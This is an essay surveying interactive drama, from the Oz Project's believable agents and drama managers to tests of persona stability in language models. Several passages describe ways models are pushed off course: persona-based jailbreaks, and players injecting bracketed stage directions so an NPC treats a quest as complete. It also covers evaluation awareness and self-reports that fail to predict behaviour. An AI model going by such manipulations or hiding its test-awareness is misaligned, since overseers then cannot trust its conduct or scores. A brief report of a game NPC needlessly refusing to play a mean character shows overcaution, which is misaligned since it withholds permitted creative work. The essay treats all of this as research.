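# Interactive drama and game characters as tests of persona stability in language models

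## What it means for a character to hold, and for a test of it to be valid

Interactive drama is a story in which the player takes part as a character and affects what happens. Unlike a playwright, its writer has to create a character without knowing what the player will say to it. Researchers and game studios have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, first with hand-written rules and recently with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. Because a language model can play almost anyone, researchers now also put models into scripted scenes to test how well they keep to a character, and hope to learn how the same models will behave with the public.

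PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a 2025 exchange in *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in China under the Song dynasty. A player asked a villager named Zhao Dali what to cook at home with ketchup and potatoes. Zhao Dali suggested deep-frying the potatoes but ruled out the ketchup because "Tomatoes weren't known in China back then." A man living under the Song could hardly call his own time "back then" or know about a fruit that nobody in China had seen. He also didn't object to the potatoes, although they come from the Americas too.

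Zhao Dali is a non-player character (NPC), a character controlled by software. He has a persona, a stable set of traits, values, knowledge and manner that the system presents as its own. A persona given to a model by a prompt or script is an assigned role. The ketchup question is an example of player pressure, meaning anything a player does that the author did not plan for, whether the player is hostile, playful, confused or sincere. A better answer would have been a deflection, an in-character reply that acknowledges the player and returns to the story. Zhao Dali runs caravans, so he might have asked which country ketchup comes from and what it sells for. Persona stability means keeping the defining parts of a persona under such pressure and over time. Zhao Dali kept his manner but not the limits of his knowledge, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether he stayed in character would not record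 both results.

### Two things called persona stability

A chat model with no assigned role still has a default persona, usually the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. "Persona stability" can therefore mean that a model keeps an assigned role or that it keeps its default persona, and keeping one can mean giving up the other.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found evidence of this trade-off inside language models. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles and averaged the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes, for each role. The roles differed mainly along one direction, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default persona was at the consultants' end. They then shifted the activations along that direction while the models wrote. Without a shift,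 a model playing a lawyer would typically take up the job but still introduce itself as a language model. A slight shift away from the assistant's end made models more likely to inhabit the role fully, and a larger one made them mystical and theatrical. Shifts along this direction also affected how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded, which are prompts that get a model to misbehave by casting it as someone who would. Making a model commit more fully to a role may therefore also make it less dependable as an assistant.

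The two personas do overlap, though. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into thousands of separate features and compared three settings: the plain assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in a story the model was writing. At the three depths of the network they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story characters. The model therefore keeps much more of the assistant when it plays a character than when it writes about one. When the researchers amplified certain features, the assistant returned to comment on the performance after the role had begun to speak.

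Both results come from interventions inside a few open models, and neither shows whether models that keep roles well also tend to keep their default persona well. Either kind of persona can also drift, fading over a long conversation even when no single attack breaks it.

### Stability and rigidity

A character who never changes is a bad character. The Oz Project, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, studied believable agents, meaning autonomous characters that seem alive and have a personality, whether or not they are realistic or clever. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) includes growth and change consistent with a character's personality among the group's requirements. For example, a cheerful innkeeper who learns that her son has died should not go on joking as before. Her mood changes, and perhaps her relations with everyone in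 the room, but she is the same woman as long as she remembers the same things, cares about the same people and grieves in her own way.

Zhao Dali gives an example of rigidity too. RPGFan's *Why We Don't Want LLMs in RPGs* recounts its writer's polite attempt to end a chat with him and leave for a martial-arts tournament. Zhao Dali asked why the writer was in such a hurry, asked which tournament it was, though it was taking place ten feet away, wished the writer well, and then asked again about the hurry. The character couldn't adapt when the conversation moved on, even though nobody had attacked the persona.

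Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define the distinction in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*. A character has an identity *I*, which stays constant, and a state *A*, which can change each turn. The state at turn *t* depends on the state at turn *t* − 1, the latest event, and *I*, so the same insult affects different characters differently. Every reply must also fit *I*. Their example is a calm, introverted woman who is repeatedly provoked. She is rigid if she responds with the same courtesy each time, but she loses her persona if she turns into a brawler. Moving from politeness to cold withdrawal lets her react while keeping her identity.

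Scoring this is harder than defining it. Qi and colleagues take the lower of an identity score and a state score, so that convincing emotion cannot make up for a broken identity. Within the identity score, a trait earns 1 if the reply clearly shows it, 0 if the reply contradicts it and 0.25 if it doesn't come up. The total is 0.4 times the lowest trait score plus 0.6 times the average. A reply that clearly shows two of a character's three traits and doesn't bring up the third gets 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55, and their system rewrites anything below 0.6. They say that an introvert need not act introverted in every turn, but their formula gives the highest identity scores to characters who display every trait in every reply, which is close to the rigidity they set out to fix.

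Even with a better formula, some cases would be hard to score, such as a justified change of mind. Zhao Dali begins his conversation with the RPGFan writer by complaining that training is pointless for a man without a wife. The writer replies that martial arts are for disciplining oneself and protecting the weak, and two exchanges later Zhao Dali agrees and resolves to go on looking after people. His last line contradicts his first, but he has heard a reason that a lonely martial artist could well accept. Running the scene again with a bad argument would help distinguish persuasion from compliance, because a character who was merely complying would give way just as easily.

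A character can also lie without the model breaking persona. If a smuggler tells a customs officer that she has never seen the harbour, the lie fits her character, but a scorer who checks her words against a fact sheet will mark it as an error. To avoid this, the scorer has to know what she knows, what she wants and whom she is talking to. A model that had forgotten about the harbour could produce the same sentence, so the test also needs a later scene where she talks to her accomplices and has no reason to lie.

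The third case is a refusal that breaks the fiction. Inverse's *I Told an AI-Powered NPC to Poison All the Other NPCs* describes setting up a mean character named Regina and having trouble getting her to be mean at all. Told that she was going too far, Regina replied that she had no personal beliefs or opinions "as I am an AI language model". The reply fails completely as a performance of Regina, even though the default assistant persona stays perfectly stable. Sometimes, however, a model should leave the fiction. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's rule that its Claude models should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. Sincerity is hard to judge because a player who asks a character whether it is a machine may type the same words whether they are joking or have really begun to wonder.

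### Kinds of player pressure

*Where Winds Meet* provides good examples of what players do to game characters. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) describes a player who ended a quest by repeating an NPC's phrases back as questions, and another who apparently told a character, falsely, that "her husband died". The outlet Console & PC Gaming describes a third method, in which the player types a stage direction in brackets to the effect that the task is complete. Most of what players do falls into six kinds.

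| Kind of pressure | Example | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic talk | A player asks a Song-dynasty villager for a ketchup recipe | The limits of the character's knowledge |
| Contradiction of established facts | A player insists that Zhao Dali has fathered her character's child | The character's own history |
| Repetition | A player returns each phrase as a question | Goals and judgement, while patience may run out |
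| Emotional appeal | A player brings false news of a death | Values, while mood may change |
| Out-of-fiction request | A player tells a character that he exists only in a video game | The role, unless the person sincerely needs an answer from outside it |
| Attempt to skip the plot | A player writes in brackets that the quest is done | What has and hasn't happened in the story |

The kinds overlap. False news of a husband's death both contradicts the facts and appeals to the emotions, and the right response depends on which part the character can check. Grief is appropriate if she has good grounds to believe the news, but not if her husband is standing beside her. The player who convinced Zhao Dali of a pregnancy went on to demand child support and then announced that the child had died. Any grief at that stage followed logically enough from his earlier mistake of accepting the child.

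The bracket trick probably works because the chatbot also narrates its own gestures in brackets, so the player's text looks like part of the game's narration. A character who falls for it could keep all his traits even though the story is ruined, which is a reason to score the persona and the story separately.

### What makes a test valid

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and two of their ideas apply here. The first is predictive validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An investigator gives a test, later obtains an independent measure of the behaviour that matters, called the criterion, and computes the correlation between them. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something he does care about.

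Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It matters most when no single criterion is adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator needs other evidence, such as whether friends rate the high scorers as tense, because the test might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Similarly, if a model left its role in 12 of 100 scenes, the claim that it has a stable persona is an interpretation of that record and needs further support.

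In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test. He named two main threats. A test may be too narrow, such as a set of scenes in which every player is rude and none is grieving or confused. Or its scores may partly reflect something else, such as a model's memory for early turns or its skill at period dialogue. Messick thought the second threat was especially real in "authentic" simulations, because their rich context supplies clues that help people respond. For a language model, the most troublesome clue is one that reveals it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of this "evaluation awareness".

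Researchers disagree about what a construct is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl, for whom a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. For language models, he rejects Borsboom's stricter view that the property must exist and cause the scores, partly because studies of models' internals have mostly isolated narrow mechanisms. Lu and colleagues' axis is a candidate for something broader, though only for the default persona. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), who apply this literature to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that a score can be valid for predicting a particular outcome even when people disagree about what it measures.

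A test's consistency does not show that it is valid. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits 30 times. One scale measured guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse doubtful requests. Answers to its 16 items were highly consistent with one another (a reliability of .936, where 1 is the maximum). People then rated the models' actual replies. Given how consistent the human ratings were, the correlation between questionnaire and behaviour could have reached about .78, but it was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The mean correlation across all five scales was .09.

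Other papers report similar results. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) finds that models' stable self-descriptions do not consistently predict what they do in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), also with 25 models, finds that self-reports often fail to predict which model ranks higher when behaviour is measured. There is more reason to expect a scripted scene to predict behaviour, because it records behaviour directly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a self-report and later behaviour may agree: some stable state of the model may shape both, or the self-report may just still be in the prompt when the model acts. The same distinction applies to scripted scenes. If a model holds a role only while the character sheet is in the prompt, the scene would tell us little about how the model behaves in a conversation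 without one.

### The question in testable form

A persona test might be used to claim that if model A holds its role better than model B in scripted scenes, A will also hold its persona better in real use. Salaudeen and colleagues give claims of this type a standard form, in which a higher score on the measurement predicts a higher score on the criterion. To test this, researchers would score many models in the same scenes, score the same models independently on conversations with real users, and compare the two rankings. If both scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the model that leads in the test also leads in use with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Contreras's mean correlation of .09 would give 53 per cent, barely better than chance, and a correlation of .50 would give 67 per cent.

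Whether the scenes predict behavior in open-ended deployment, where users choose the topic, purpose and length of a conversation, may depend on which persona those users meet. Some users ask a model to play a companion or a game character, so the test and the criterion both concern an assigned role. Most assistants, though, appear as themselves. The scenes then measure how well a model holds an assigned role, while the criterion is how well it holds its own persona, and researchers have to show that the two are correlated. Danilov and colleagues' shared features give some reason to expect that they are, and general competence might well raise both. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the correlation could even be negative.

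Results also depend on who plays the human side, which in many tests is a second model, called a simulated user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on customer-service tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate by almost 9 percentage points, and success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real American participants by an average of 15.1 points across difficulty levels. Because the study kept the agent fixed, it shows that simulation distorts scores but not whether it changes how models rank. The ranking would stay the same if every model's score shifted by the same amount.

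A handful of models won't settle it either way. Even with 25, Contreras's 95 per cent interval for guardedness ran from −.49 to +.16.

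## The Oz Project: live actors under a hidden director, and agents built to be believable

A novelist or film-maker makes every decision about a character before the audience arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Entertainment*, a summary of a talk on the Oz Project, argues that an interactive work can have the emotional force of a film only if the computer makes such decisions during play. Before the group wrote software to do this, Margaret Kelso, Peter Weyhrauch and Joseph Bates tried the idea on a stage, with people in place of programs. Their experiment, published in 1993, is still better known than any of the project's software.

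### The bus station

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.4*, describes the set, a bus station, as a few boxes, some chairs and a table in a studio theatre. Three trained actors played an unhelpful clerk, a nearly blind passenger and a young man known as the punk. They improvised while a director sent them instructions through wireless headphones. The director worked from a plot graph, a diagram of the events that could happen in the story. He or she stood in for a drama manager, the part of a system that tracks the whole story and steers events or characters towards the author's plan.

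The participant had no script either. The researchers told her only to buy a bus ticket to a relative's funeral, but the errand was a decoy. The clerk kept her waiting, and then the passenger asked her for help. Meanwhile the young man begged for money, grew more insistent and finally drew a knife. He cut the clerk's telephone line, and the clerk offered the participant a gun.

In the best-known run, the participant took the gun, stood behind the young man and fired into the air. The actor dropped to the ground without waiting for the director. He had to decide at once what the shot meant, whether he was playing a man who had been hit or one who was diving for cover. A program could have done the same only if its author had foreseen a warning shot.

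Participants found the experience gripping, and one described it as going from normal to out of control within seconds. The spectators were bored, some so much that they lost track of events. *1994* describes them as a handful of computer scientists in an otherwise empty theatre. Mateas (2004), in *Façade and The Bus Station*, adds that they found the performance inconsistent as well as slow, because the director sometimes told the actors to reverse what they were doing.

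Kelso, Weyhrauch and Bates concluded that a pace that suits someone inside a drama can be far too slow for someone watching it. They also took the participants' reactions as support for their design, in which the player joins a cast of fairly independent characters and a drama manager guides the whole. But people did all the work that the software would have to do. The experiment therefore showed that such a drama would be worth building, which is how Mateas understands its purpose, but did not show whether anyone could build it. Weyhrauch later wrote a program that searches for the next event as the director had done.

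The gap between players and onlookers may not occur in every interactive drama. Mateas later saw spectators laugh and offer suggestions while others played *Façade*, which he made with Andrew Stern. Stern suspected that the director of the bus station drama had left long pauses to give the participant time to think.

For persona stability, the complaint about inconsistency matters more than the one about pace. The onlookers noticed characters changing course for no visible reason, but the participants, who had a knife in front of them, seem not to have minded. A person or judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) scoring a finished transcript is in the onlookers' position, and may penalise lapses that no player would have noticed. This helps when testing whether the character stayed consistent, but is a flaw if the test is meant to predict whether players enjoy themselves.

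### What believability requires

In *Believable Agents* (1997), his doctoral thesis within the Oz Project, Bryan Loyall asked what an author must supply when there is no actor. He points out that a playwright need not specify that characters can talk while walking, because actors bring that ability to the part. He counts a character as believable if it allows the audience to suspend disbelief and convincingly portrays the personality they expect or come to expect. He drew six requirements for believability from the writings of animators, playwrights and actors.

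Personality comes first, and Loyall uses the word to mean all the details of behaviour, thought and emotion that make up an individual. In *Casablanca*, Rick and Captain Renault both drink, but for different reasons and in different ways, and each would be a weaker character if they drank alike. Programmers make a similar mistake when they give every character the same walking routine. Emotion has to be individual too. Fear might make a shy character back away and a schoolyard bully turn aggressive, so a program that made every frightened character retreat would misrepresent the bully.

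Self-motivation means doing things that nobody has prompted. Loyall quotes the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, who say that cartoon characters before 1930 thought only in reaction to something that had just happened. Then an animator drew Pluto looking into the camera and snorting, and the dog seemed alive. A game character who speaks only when spoken to has the same fault as those earlier cartoon characters.

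The fourth requirement is change that suits the character, like the innkeeper's grief for her son. Loyall's example is Lyotard, a simulated housecat that could come to like or dislike a person depending on how the person treated it. Lyotard showed its liking in ways that suited that particular cat. It would have been too rigid if it had hissed at someone who had been kind to it all evening, and out of character if it had started fetching slippers.

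An author can't make a social relationship believable just by labeling two characters as friends, because no two friendships look the same. Loyall doubts that Thumper would have treated Pluto the way he treats Bambi in the ice scene in *Bambi*, even if Thumper and Pluto had been friends, because Pluto is less vulnerable.

The sixth requirement is consistency of expression. Loyall retells an incident that the American mime Angna Enters saw in Paris. When a well-known performer didn't get a laugh he expected, he turned his head slightly towards the audience and repeated his smile with exaggeration. People laughed at the performer instead of the character, and for a full minute they missed what he did. Regina's announcement that she was an AI language model broke the illusion in much the same way.

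Consistency here means that a character's face, posture, voice and words agree at a given moment. In Loyall's scheme, whether the character is recognisably the same person an hour later depends instead on personality and change together.

He adds several abilities that artists rarely mention because every actor has them. Characters should react at a plausible speed, have limits to what they can think and do, and know the customs of their own world, as Zhao Dali failed to do with the ketchup. They should also appear to draw on the same knowledge when they speak and when they act.

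### Writing a personality in Hap

Loyall designed a programming language called Hap for writing such characters. The author gives a character goals, and for each goal writes one or more behaviours, which are sets of steps for pursuing it. Each step is either another goal or a basic action such as a jump. The author even writes a behaviour for blinking, which closes the eyes, waits 150 milliseconds and opens them. Hap does not reason about what a goal means, so a goal called "stop the fight" has no content beyond the behaviours the author has attached to it.

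Loyall's example is a mother of five with the temperament of the lead character in the sitcom *Roseanne*. Two of her children start fighting, which gives her the goal of stopping them. A simplified version of her might have three behaviours.

| Behaviour | When she may choose it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Step in | She feels energetic, and the two are nearby and are her children | Moves between them while telling them to stop |
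| Shout | Always | Tells them to stop |
| Threaten | The two are her children | Threatens them with a beating |

Hap first rules out any behaviour that has already failed for this goal or whose conditions are not met. From the rest, it selects the one the author has marked as most specific, choosing at random if several tie. Suppose the mother has some energy left and Hap selects stepping in. She starts to move and speak at the same time. If the fight shifts so that she is already standing between the children, a "success test" ends the moving step. If the children run too far off, a "context condition" fails and Hap abandons the behaviour. The goal remains, so Hap chooses again between shouting and threatening, and if those fail too, the goal fails.

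Loyall's conditions select what this particular mother would do, and she shouts at her children whether or not shouting has ever stopped a fight. A behaviour that always fails can be the right one to write if failing at it is in character. In most systems of this kind, a programmer would write the conditions to select whatever was most likely to work, so the mother would hold the children apart if she was stronger than they were and fetch help if she wasn't.

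Scott Neal Reilly, another member of the group, designed the model that produces the characters' moods. When a character succeeds or fails at an important goal, the program creates an emotion whose intensity equals the importance the author gave that goal. Two emotions of intensities *i* and *j* combine into one of log₂(2ⁱ + 2ʲ), and each emotion loses about a point a second. If two goals of importance 6 fail together, the character's sadness is 7 and takes about seven seconds to wear off. Adding a failure of importance 2 to one of importance 6 raises the sadness only to about 6.1, so a minor failure adds little to a major one. The author also writes a map from emotions to styles of action, which turns the bully's fear into aggression. This map stays fixed while the emotions change, the same division that Qi and colleagues make almost thirty years later between a fixed identity and a changing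 state.

The group's best-known Hap characters were the Woggles, small egg-shaped creatures who hop about a cartoon landscape. The program ran three of them, and a visitor steered a fourth with a mouse. One of the program's Woggles, Wolf, was an aggressive show-off who liked to lead games of follow-the-leader. He invited another Woggle by going up to it, greeting it and jumping away. He could have kept inviting a visitor who ignored him forever, so the group made the invitation fail after 15 seconds. If a visitor joined in but fell behind, Wolf stopped and showed his impatience, in keeping with his personality. A similar limit could have stopped Zhao Dali from continuing to ask his departing visitor about the hurry.

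Hap keeps a character stable by limiting what it can do. A visitor can't talk Wolf into being someone else, because he has only a fixed set of behaviours that his authors wrote. When a visitor does something they didn't foresee, Wolf has no fitting response and may do nothing or carry on regardless. A language model in the same position will nearly always respond, but the response may belong to a different character.

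Hap does not make a character coherent by itself. When Loyall reviewed his requirements, he credited Hap with support for personality, emotion and relationships, but wrote "no architectural support" beside both change and consistency, which were left to the author. For example, an author writing a threat in the style of Clint Eastwood's Dirty Harry has to remember to declare that it conflicts with blinking, or the program may add a blink in the middle of the stare. Mateas and Stern used Hap's successor, ABL, for *Façade*.

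### Making changes of behaviour understandable

Phoebe Sengers, a doctoral student on the project, found that good behaviours could still produce a baffling character. Wardrip-Fruin quotes her account of building the Woggles. The group first wrote behaviours such as sleeping, dancing, moping and fighting, and each was a pleasure to watch, but she called combining them into a complete creature "a nightmare". Woggles tried to fight and sleep at the same time, possibly because of a bug in how the program handled conflicting goals. But they also switched activities before anyone could tell what they were doing, or alternated between the same two. With a deadline approaching, the group stopped letting the Woggles interleave behaviours from several main goals, although Hap had been designed to allow it.

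Sengers thought the cause went beyond bugs. Programs of this type keep reconsidering which behaviour is most appropriate. Each switch may make sense given the character's goals, but an observer can't see those goals and sees only a string of short, unconnected activities. In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, she traces the problem to building an agent's parts separately and joining them afterwards, and argues that people then have trouble understanding the agent as they would a character in a story. The "schizophrenia" of her title is a metaphor she took from critics of institutional psychiatry.

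Sengers's remedy was a set of extensions to Hap called the Expressivator. *Designing Comprehensible Agents* (Sengers, 1999) makes it a design aim from the start that people should understand what an agent is doing. The agent's designer organises its behaviour around the signs that the audience is supposed to read. Wardrip-Fruin explains that the program records a sign once the audience has probably had time to see it, and uses that record in choosing what to show next. When the character changes from one behaviour to another, it performs a transition to communicate the reason. A Woggle who breaks off a fight because he is tired might first slow down, let his eyes close for a moment and back away from his opponent, rather than falling asleep in mid-fight as he would without the transition.

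*The Sims*, the household simulation game, deals with the same problem more simply, by showing players a meter for each character's needs. Wardrip-Fruin notes that players therefore understand why a character suddenly stops what she is doing and goes to the bathroom. A character in a conversation has no meters, so she has to make her reasons clear through what she says and does.

This makes persona stability harder to score. The Woggles' goals and personalities stayed exactly as written, but the creatures looked scatterbrained. A judge reading a transcript could likewise think a character is inconsistent when she turns cold for a good reason that she never reveals. Adding a transition would raise her score without changing her values or memory.

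### Believability and the observer

People also saw personality where there was only a malfunction. Because of a programming error, a timid Woggle called Shrimp would occasionally hit his head repeatedly against the ground. Bates reported that visitors noticed this at once and made up psychological explanations, which were always wrong but made Shrimp seem more alive to them. Years later, Loyall and others tested a character called Otto on children, and a bug froze part of his program so that he would not sing. The testers thought the session was ruined, but the children took the refusal as a sign of a strong will. Wardrip-Fruin, who reports both cases, cautions that the errors worked because everything around them looked ordinary, and that a character made up entirely of such errors would have failed.

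Audiences can mistake a frozen program for a strong-willed character, so their belief in a character is weak evidence that it is internally stable. Loyall's evidence from the public has the same limit. The Woggles spent about a year at the Boston Computer Museum, where staff estimated that 30,000 people used them. Visitors who liked them usually played for five to ten minutes, which is long for a public exhibit, while others saw only bouncing balls and moved on. These figures are evidence that many people found the creatures engaging, but not that anyone would have recognised Wolf after an hour, or that Wolf would have stayed in character with a visitor who was trying to upset him.

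Loyall accepted that judging whether an agent is believable is subjective. He saw no other way to assess one than the way theatregoers judge whether an actor was good as Macbeth. In her doctoral thesis, Sengers (1998) went further and treated an agent as communication between its designer and its audience. On that view, the designer sets out to produce the observer's impression, so there is no hidden fact about the character for the observer to get wrong.

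This answer is good enough for art and entertainment, since viewers can enjoy *Casablanca* without Rick having an inner life. But a tester of language models needs to know what the system will do next week with someone else. The Oz group could largely settle that question without an audience, because Wolf's goals, priorities and emotional map were in his program and didn't change between the museum's opening and closing. Bates could say that the visitors' theories about Shrimp were wrong only because he knew about the programming error.

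A language model comes with no such program to read. A tester can read the prompt that assigns the role, but the prompt does not limit the model the way Hap's behaviours limited Wolf, and Lu and colleagues' measurements of activations are a much rougher guide than source code. She is in roughly the same position as the visitors watching Shrimp, but she can turn her theory into a prediction, which they apparently didn't do. If Shrimp hit his head because he was nervous, he should have done it more when Wolf was charging at him than when he was alone. If the cause was a programming error unrelated to his fear, Wolf's approach should have made no difference.

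## Drama managers: searching for the next event and repairing a broken plot

In his doctoral thesis, *Guiding Interactive Drama* (1997), Peter Weyhrauch gave the bus station director's job to a program. Like a chess program, it looks ahead at the ways the story might continue and picks the most promising move. A program from a group at North Carolina State University instead writes the whole story in advance and repairs it when the player is about to break it. Both kinds of drama manager protect the plot partly by giving characters orders, and an order may not suit the character who receives it.

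### Searching over possible stories

An author using Weyhrauch's method first reduces the story to plot points, the events that matter to it. Some can happen only after others. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) gives the example of a safe that the player can't open before finding it and learning the combination. These constraints only determine which orders are possible, so the author also writes an evaluation function to judge which make good stories. It scores a complete sequence of plot points and everything the manager did to bring it about. According to *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005), Weyhrauch's function took account of how logically events were connected, how excited the player would be and how free she would feel.

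The manager also needs a set of moves, which in Nelson and Mateas's version are to cause a plot point, hint at it, rule it out for good, rule it out for a while and allow it again later, or end the game. Finally, a player model gives the probability of each plot point that could come next. Weyhrauch's simulated player explores at random, so every available plot point is equally likely unless the manager has hinted at one.

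A small murder mystery, with invented events and scores, shows how the parts fit together. The player is a detective, and three events can happen: a widow tells him she spent the evening of the murder at the theatre, he finds her unused ticket, and he accuses her. He can accuse her only after finding the ticket, so the events can happen in three possible orders.

| Order of events | Why the author likes or dislikes it | Invented score |
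|---|---|---|
| Alibi, ticket, accusation | The ticket exposes a lie the player had believed | 10 |
| Ticket, alibi, accusation | The player knows she is lying as she speaks | 5 |
| Ticket, accusation, alibi | The alibi comes too late to matter | 3 |

The alibi and the ticket are equally likely to come first. If the alibi does, the rest of the order is fixed and the story scores 10. If the ticket does, the alibi and the accusation are equally likely to follow, and the average score is 4. If the manager does nothing, the expected score is therefore (10 + 4)/2 = 7.

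Suppose a maid can mention that the widow wants to speak to the detective, and that this hint makes the alibi three times as likely as the ticket. The expected score rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, or 7.5 after a penalty of 1 for manipulating the player. The manager could also make the widow walk up to the detective and recite her alibi unasked. That guarantees the best story, which scores 10, but the author's penalty of 4 for such blatant manipulation reduces the score to 6, so the manager chooses the maid's hint. If the detective finds the ticket first anyway, the manager recalculates. A second hint would now be worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 − 1 = 3.5, less than the expected score of 4 without one.

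A person can do this search by hand with three plot points, but the number of possible stories grows exponentially as the author adds more. Weyhrauch worked with *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of the text mystery *Deadline*, whose symmetries let him compress the entire search into a table of about 2.7 million entries. He also tried a shortcut called SAS+, which searches only one or a few steps ahead, then completes each story at random several times and averages the scores. The average story scored at the 99th percentile of stories produced without a manager when he used the full search, and at the 97th when he used SAS+ looking one step ahead. Both figures come from a simulated player that moved through lists of plot points without reading prose or talking to characters.

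### *Anchorhead*

Nelson and Mateas tried the shortcut on a larger story, the second day of Michael S. Gentry's *Anchorhead*, a text game in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. The player has just moved to a town where her husband has inherited a mansion. In one subplot, she finds a telescope and sees an evil god approaching on a comet. In the other, a homeless man knows a secret about her husband's family and wants a protective amulet from the magic shop.

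In their example, the shopkeeper opens a puzzle box for the player, the game reports this plot point to the manager, and the manager withholds the amulet for now. When the player asks for it, he takes it out, admires it and absent-mindedly puts it back in the case. She will probably conclude that he is vague. If the manager later makes the amulet available again, he will hand it over, although nothing in him has changed.

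The shortcut did much less for *Anchorhead*. The average managed story scored at the 64th percentile, and when Nelson and Mateas gave the manager extra moves, enough in principle to control almost every event, its stories came out worse than with no manager. A thorough search could not do worse than no manager, because doing nothing is always one of its options. But SAS+ evaluates each move as if the manager will never make another, so it handles moves badly when they help only in combination with a later one, such as withholding the amulet now in order to release it at a better moment.

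*Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management* (Nelson, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) moved the computation to before the game. The program plays thousands of simulated games and learns to estimate how well each partly finished story, or state, will turn out. After every event, it adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards its estimate for the new one. At the end of each game, the author's function scores the finished story, and over many games these scores gradually change the estimates for earlier states. During play, the manager picks the move that leads to the state with the highest estimate.

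They also trained the manager with a new simulated player that uses the manager's own value estimates. It moves to state *s* with a probability proportional to exp(*αβV*), where *V* is the estimated value of *s* and *β* is 1 unless the manager has encouraged that state. A positive *α* makes the player cooperative and a negative one makes it hostile. For example, if two states have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and *α* is −10, the player picks the worse one about 88 per cent of the time. The best version was trained on a mix of hostile and cooperative play. The researchers then tested every manager with the ordinary random player. The figures below are percentiles among unmanaged stories, and the *Anchorhead* ones cover a single subplot.

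| Manager | *Tea for Three*, average story | *Anchorhead* subplot, average story | *Anchorhead* subplot, median story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (SAS+) | 96.3 | 42.5 | 50.5 |
| Learning with the random player | 81.2 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| Learning with the mixed player | 91.3 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

Training the manager against a sometimes hostile player improved its results with a player who meant no harm. Nelson and colleagues think this is because a hostile player forces the manager to learn to avoid states where the story is easy to ruin. Without a manager, stories on the *Anchorhead* subplot fell into three clusters of quality, which suggests that a few decisions largely determined how good a story was. All three clusters remained when the manager used search. Training with the random player removed nearly all of the worst cluster, and training with the sometimes hostile player left a single cluster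 towards the top of the quality range.

In the table, search came first on *Tea for Three* and last on *Anchorhead*, with the same simulated player both times. Ranking systems by a scripted test on one story can therefore lead to choosing the wrong manager for another.

None of the managers did well on the larger part of *Anchorhead*, which included both subplots. Nelson and colleagues again added moves that would be hard to build into the real game, and this time the learning manager scored very well, but its stories were nearly all the same. Although the evaluation function rewarded leaving the player choices, the manager still found a few good stories and made one of them happen every time.

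### Repairing a plan

Mimesis, a system from North Carolina State, starts from a finished story. In *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds*, Young and Riedl write that the story's author supplies the actions possible in the game's world and how the story should end. A planner then works out a sequence of actions for all the characters, including the player's character.

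The player hasn't seen this plan, and often shouldn't, because suspense depends on not knowing what comes next. A player who takes the story seriously can therefore disrupt the plot without meaning to. Harris gives the example of a driver who hears about car thefts on the radio and locks her car, when the story needed a thief to steal it.

The planner can detect the problem because it records why each step is possible. Every step has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are true afterwards. A causal link, written *s*₁ →ᵉ *s*₂, means that step *s*₁ makes condition *e* true and the later step *s*₂ requires it. An action breaks the link if it makes *e* false between *s*₁ and *s*₂. Here *e* is "the car is unlocked", which is true from the start of the story, and *s*₂ is the theft.

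Harris uses an Indiana Jones scene to illustrate both of the system's responses. The player, as Jones, is in a temple where a golden idol sits on a pedestal rigged with a trap. In the plan, he fills a bag with sand, swaps it for the idol and walks out, but the player reaches straight for the idol. The swap requires the idol to be on its pedestal and the trap to be unsprung, and grabbing the idol would make both conditions false.

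One response is intervention, which replaces the player's action with a similar one that doesn't break the plot. For example, a colleague seizes Jones's wrist and warns him about the trap, so the idol stays where it is and the original plan still works.

The other is accommodation, in which the system lets Jones take the idol and plans a new story from there. He now runs for the exit with a boulder rolling after him, and the ending changes little. But if the plot also needed a second treasure from the temple, the planner would have to find him another way in, because the boulder would be blocking the entrance.

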